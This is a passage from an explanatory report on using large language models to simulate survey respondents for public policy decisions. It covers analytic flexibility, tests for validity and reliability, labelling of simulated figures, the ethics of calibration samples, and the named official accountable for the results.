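The department has to choose how to produce a prediction before it can correct one, and small choices can matter a great deal. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, studied 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured how strongly they believed that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two scores was 0.26.

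Cummins then simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying only the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, how many personal facts it received, and whether it saw the questions together or separately. The simulated correlations between the two attitudes ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. One of the best setups gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. A researcher could therefore report a positive correlation, a negative one, or none, and defend every choice behind the result.

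The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. But the simulated results extended well outside that range. Cummins also found that no setup was best overall, since those that did well on one measure often did poorly on another.

Trying many setups and keeping the one that best matches people can also mislead, because a setup may match well by luck. Cummins also checked how well each setup ranked the 85 people on each questionnaire, and the highest correlations were 0.36 and 0.32. If all 252 setups had been worthless and unrelated to each other, the best would still have reached about 0.30 by luck. The setups were related, and those with more personal facts generally did better, so luck probably doesn't fully explain the results. To avoid relying on a lucky match, the department can choose a setup using half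 of its human answers and test it on the other half.

Some choices improve accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a person's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But it is hard to tell a real improvement from a lucky one, or from a choice an official made because it gave a convenient answer.

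Cummins recommends two remedies from the rest of social science, which are to show the results of all the reasonable setups and to register the chosen one in advance. For the department, the order would be:

1. Try out setups on old human answers and keep a list of all of them, including the rejected ones.
2. Publish the chosen model and version, the full prompts, the personal facts and their order, the settings, the method of correction and the largest acceptable error.
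3. Collect new human answers and run the registered setup.
4. Publish its result beside the results of the other reasonable setups.

Registration is weaker for simulations than for surveys, because anyone can run a simulation privately, look at the result and then "register" it. The new human answers solve this problem, since nobody can see them in advance. If the range in step 4 runs from 45% to 72% approval across reasonable setups, the results don't establish that a majority approves.

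### Repeating a simulation doesn't validate it

A department might also run its simulation again and treat getting the same answer as a sign that the answer is right. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues tested whether that kind of consistency is good evidence by repeating a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three human samples for comparison, according to CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break's *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a summary from their research centre.

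| Source of the answers | Share of consistency checks passed between waves |
|---|---|
| LLM, all respondents generated in one batch | 0.59 |
| LLM, respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| LLM, varied personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The most elaborate method's results were almost as consistent when repeated as people's were. But average agreement with people stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, and the better methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. A department that ran its simulation three times and got 70% each time would learn only that the model was stable. The survey was about food, but moral questions are unlikely to be easier to simulate.

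Repeatability, which Rothschild and colleagues call reliability, is one of four things they would test:

| Test | What the department would check |
|---|---|
| Validity | Do the simulated answers respond to the question asked, or do they reflect stereotypes and impossible combinations? |
| Performance | How far are they from real people's answers to this question? |
| Sensitivity | Does the result change with a reworded prompt or a different model? |
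| Reliability | Does the same setup give the same result next month? |

If the department plans to use combinations of answers, it should test those too. Barrie and Cerina found that simulated people's opinions are more strongly correlated with one another than real people's. A model could correctly predict that 40% of people oppose the age rule and 30% oppose ranking by survival, but wrongly predict that these are mostly the same people. The department might then look for a single compromise when the two groups need separate ones.

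Rothschild and colleagues want researchers to set the acceptable error before using the model, but don't propose a universal figure. Researchers can base the figure on the decision. Suppose the minister will adopt the age rule only if at least 55% of adults approve. An estimate of 58.7% with a margin of error of 4.6 points isn't precise enough, because true support could be 54%. An estimate of 65% with the same margin would be precise enough.

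### What each use requires

The four uses of a proxy need different tests, because they rely on the model to different degrees.

| Use | Minimum test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Improving wording | Show the final version to several real readers | Readers find the model's version harder to understand |
| Flagging problems | Plant known problems in some documents, mix in sound ones, and count misses and false alarms | It misses a serious problem, or reviewers begin to skip their own reading |
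| Advising | Collect a calibration sample for this question, with enough people from each affected group | The error for any of those groups exceeds the limit |
| Replacing people | Test random questions from a fixed list on real people, and repeat the test regularly | The question is not on the list |

The department needs no calibration sample when it uses an LLM to improve a questionnaire's wording, because it isn't relying on a predicted number. Rothschild and colleagues consider this a lower-risk use, since people can inspect the finished questionnaire. They suggest testing an LLM by comparing its comments on questionnaires with those experts have already made. Another LLM shouldn't be the main judge, because LLMs tend to prefer text that LLMs wrote.

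When a model flags problems for reviewers, the most important figure is the share it misses, and a small test can't show that this share is low. If the model finds all 30 problems that an ethics committee planted, its true miss rate could still be about one in ten. As a rule of thumb, after *n* successes and no misses, this rate could be as high as 3/*n*, so the committee would need about 300 planted problems to show that the model misses no more than 1%. Few committees could assemble that many, which is a good reason for members to keep reading the applications.

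Advising requires the full procedure, including registration and separate results for each group. The department also shouldn't use the model to fill in answers for groups that its survey barely reached. Rothschild and colleagues warn that the risk grows where human data are sparse or absent.

Replacement is the hardest use to test, because a department that asks nobody has no human answers to correct the model's predictions against. Rothschild and colleagues place full replacement essentially outside total survey error, the standard framework for errors in surveys, because it assumes human respondents. They rank simulated responses as the riskiest of the main survey tasks they consider. The closest a department could come to a sound test is to have people answer a random 500 from the list of ventilator pairs and the model answer the rest. The department would still need new human answers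 whenever the model or public opinion changed, and it would still have to meet any duty to consult even if the model passed.

### Labelling the result

Readers need to know that a figure is simulated before they can judge it. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves "participants" and "respondents" for human beings. Under the code, researchers should not call AI-created data a "poll" or "survey". They must also explain how they generated any AI responses, report the number of human responses, and state what the AI did and how people checked it.

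The number of human responses matters more now that companies sell samples that mix real and simulated respondents. 50+1 notes that Qualtrics, a survey company, lets clients combine human and simulated panels on one platform. A "sample of 2,000" could therefore contain 1,900 people or 100. The maternal health "poll" would not have met the code's standard. If the department followed the code, it might write: "A model estimate, corrected with the answers of 400 UK adults, suggests that 59% would approve."

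The label should be in the same sentence as the figure, because people repeat figures without their footnotes. In August 2026 an organisation admitted that it had made up polls as a "short-term social experiment". By then, according to AAPOR (2026), at least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had shared them.

AAPOR's code covers honesty about methods but does not set a standard of accuracy. A department could disclose everything the code requires and still publish an estimate that is off by 12 points.

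### The people behind the data

The calibration sample consists of real people, so collecting it may need approval from an ethics committee even if the simulation doesn't. Rothschild and colleagues argue that AI increases researchers' duties to participants, because it can infer new things about them and reuse their answers later. The department should therefore tell the 400 people that their answers will be used to correct a model, and whether they will also be used to train one. It should also keep their identities out of public chatbots. According to Deane, the Pew Research Center prohibits putting respondents' identifying information into open AI tools.

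Under the US federal rules on human research, a study can involve a human subject if researchers obtain, use or generate identifiable private information about a living person. This doesn't cover an invented person, but a digital twin of a named patient, built from her records to predict what she thinks about withdrawing ventilators, might well bring her within the rules even though nobody has spoken to her. A team planning such a twin should ask its ethics committee before building it.

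### Who answers for it, and when to stop

Rothschild and colleagues say that responsibility stays with the researchers, who should state who oversees the AI and how they decided that its output was good enough. In the department, one named official should hold this responsibility and have the authority to reject the result. She would sign a statement that she had seen the registered plan, the error for each affected group and the results from other setups. If a supplier refused to reveal its model or prompts, she couldn't sign. For an ethics committee, the chair is the natural choice for this role.

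She also needs to write down, before the first result arrives, the conditions under which she will stop using the proxy. Models can change quickly. Rothschild and colleagues note that within a year, LLMs went from consistently giving a group's middle answer to producing a spread of answers. The department can detect such a change by asking the model the same 50 questions every month. If the predictions shift while the prompts and settings stay the same, the model has probably changed, and the old correction no longer applies.

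That check can't detect a change in public opinion. Only new human answers would reveal one, so each calibration sample needs an expiry date, which should be made earlier if there is a major news story. The department also has to keep a survey contract in place, or it will have no alternative when the official tells it to stop using the proxy.
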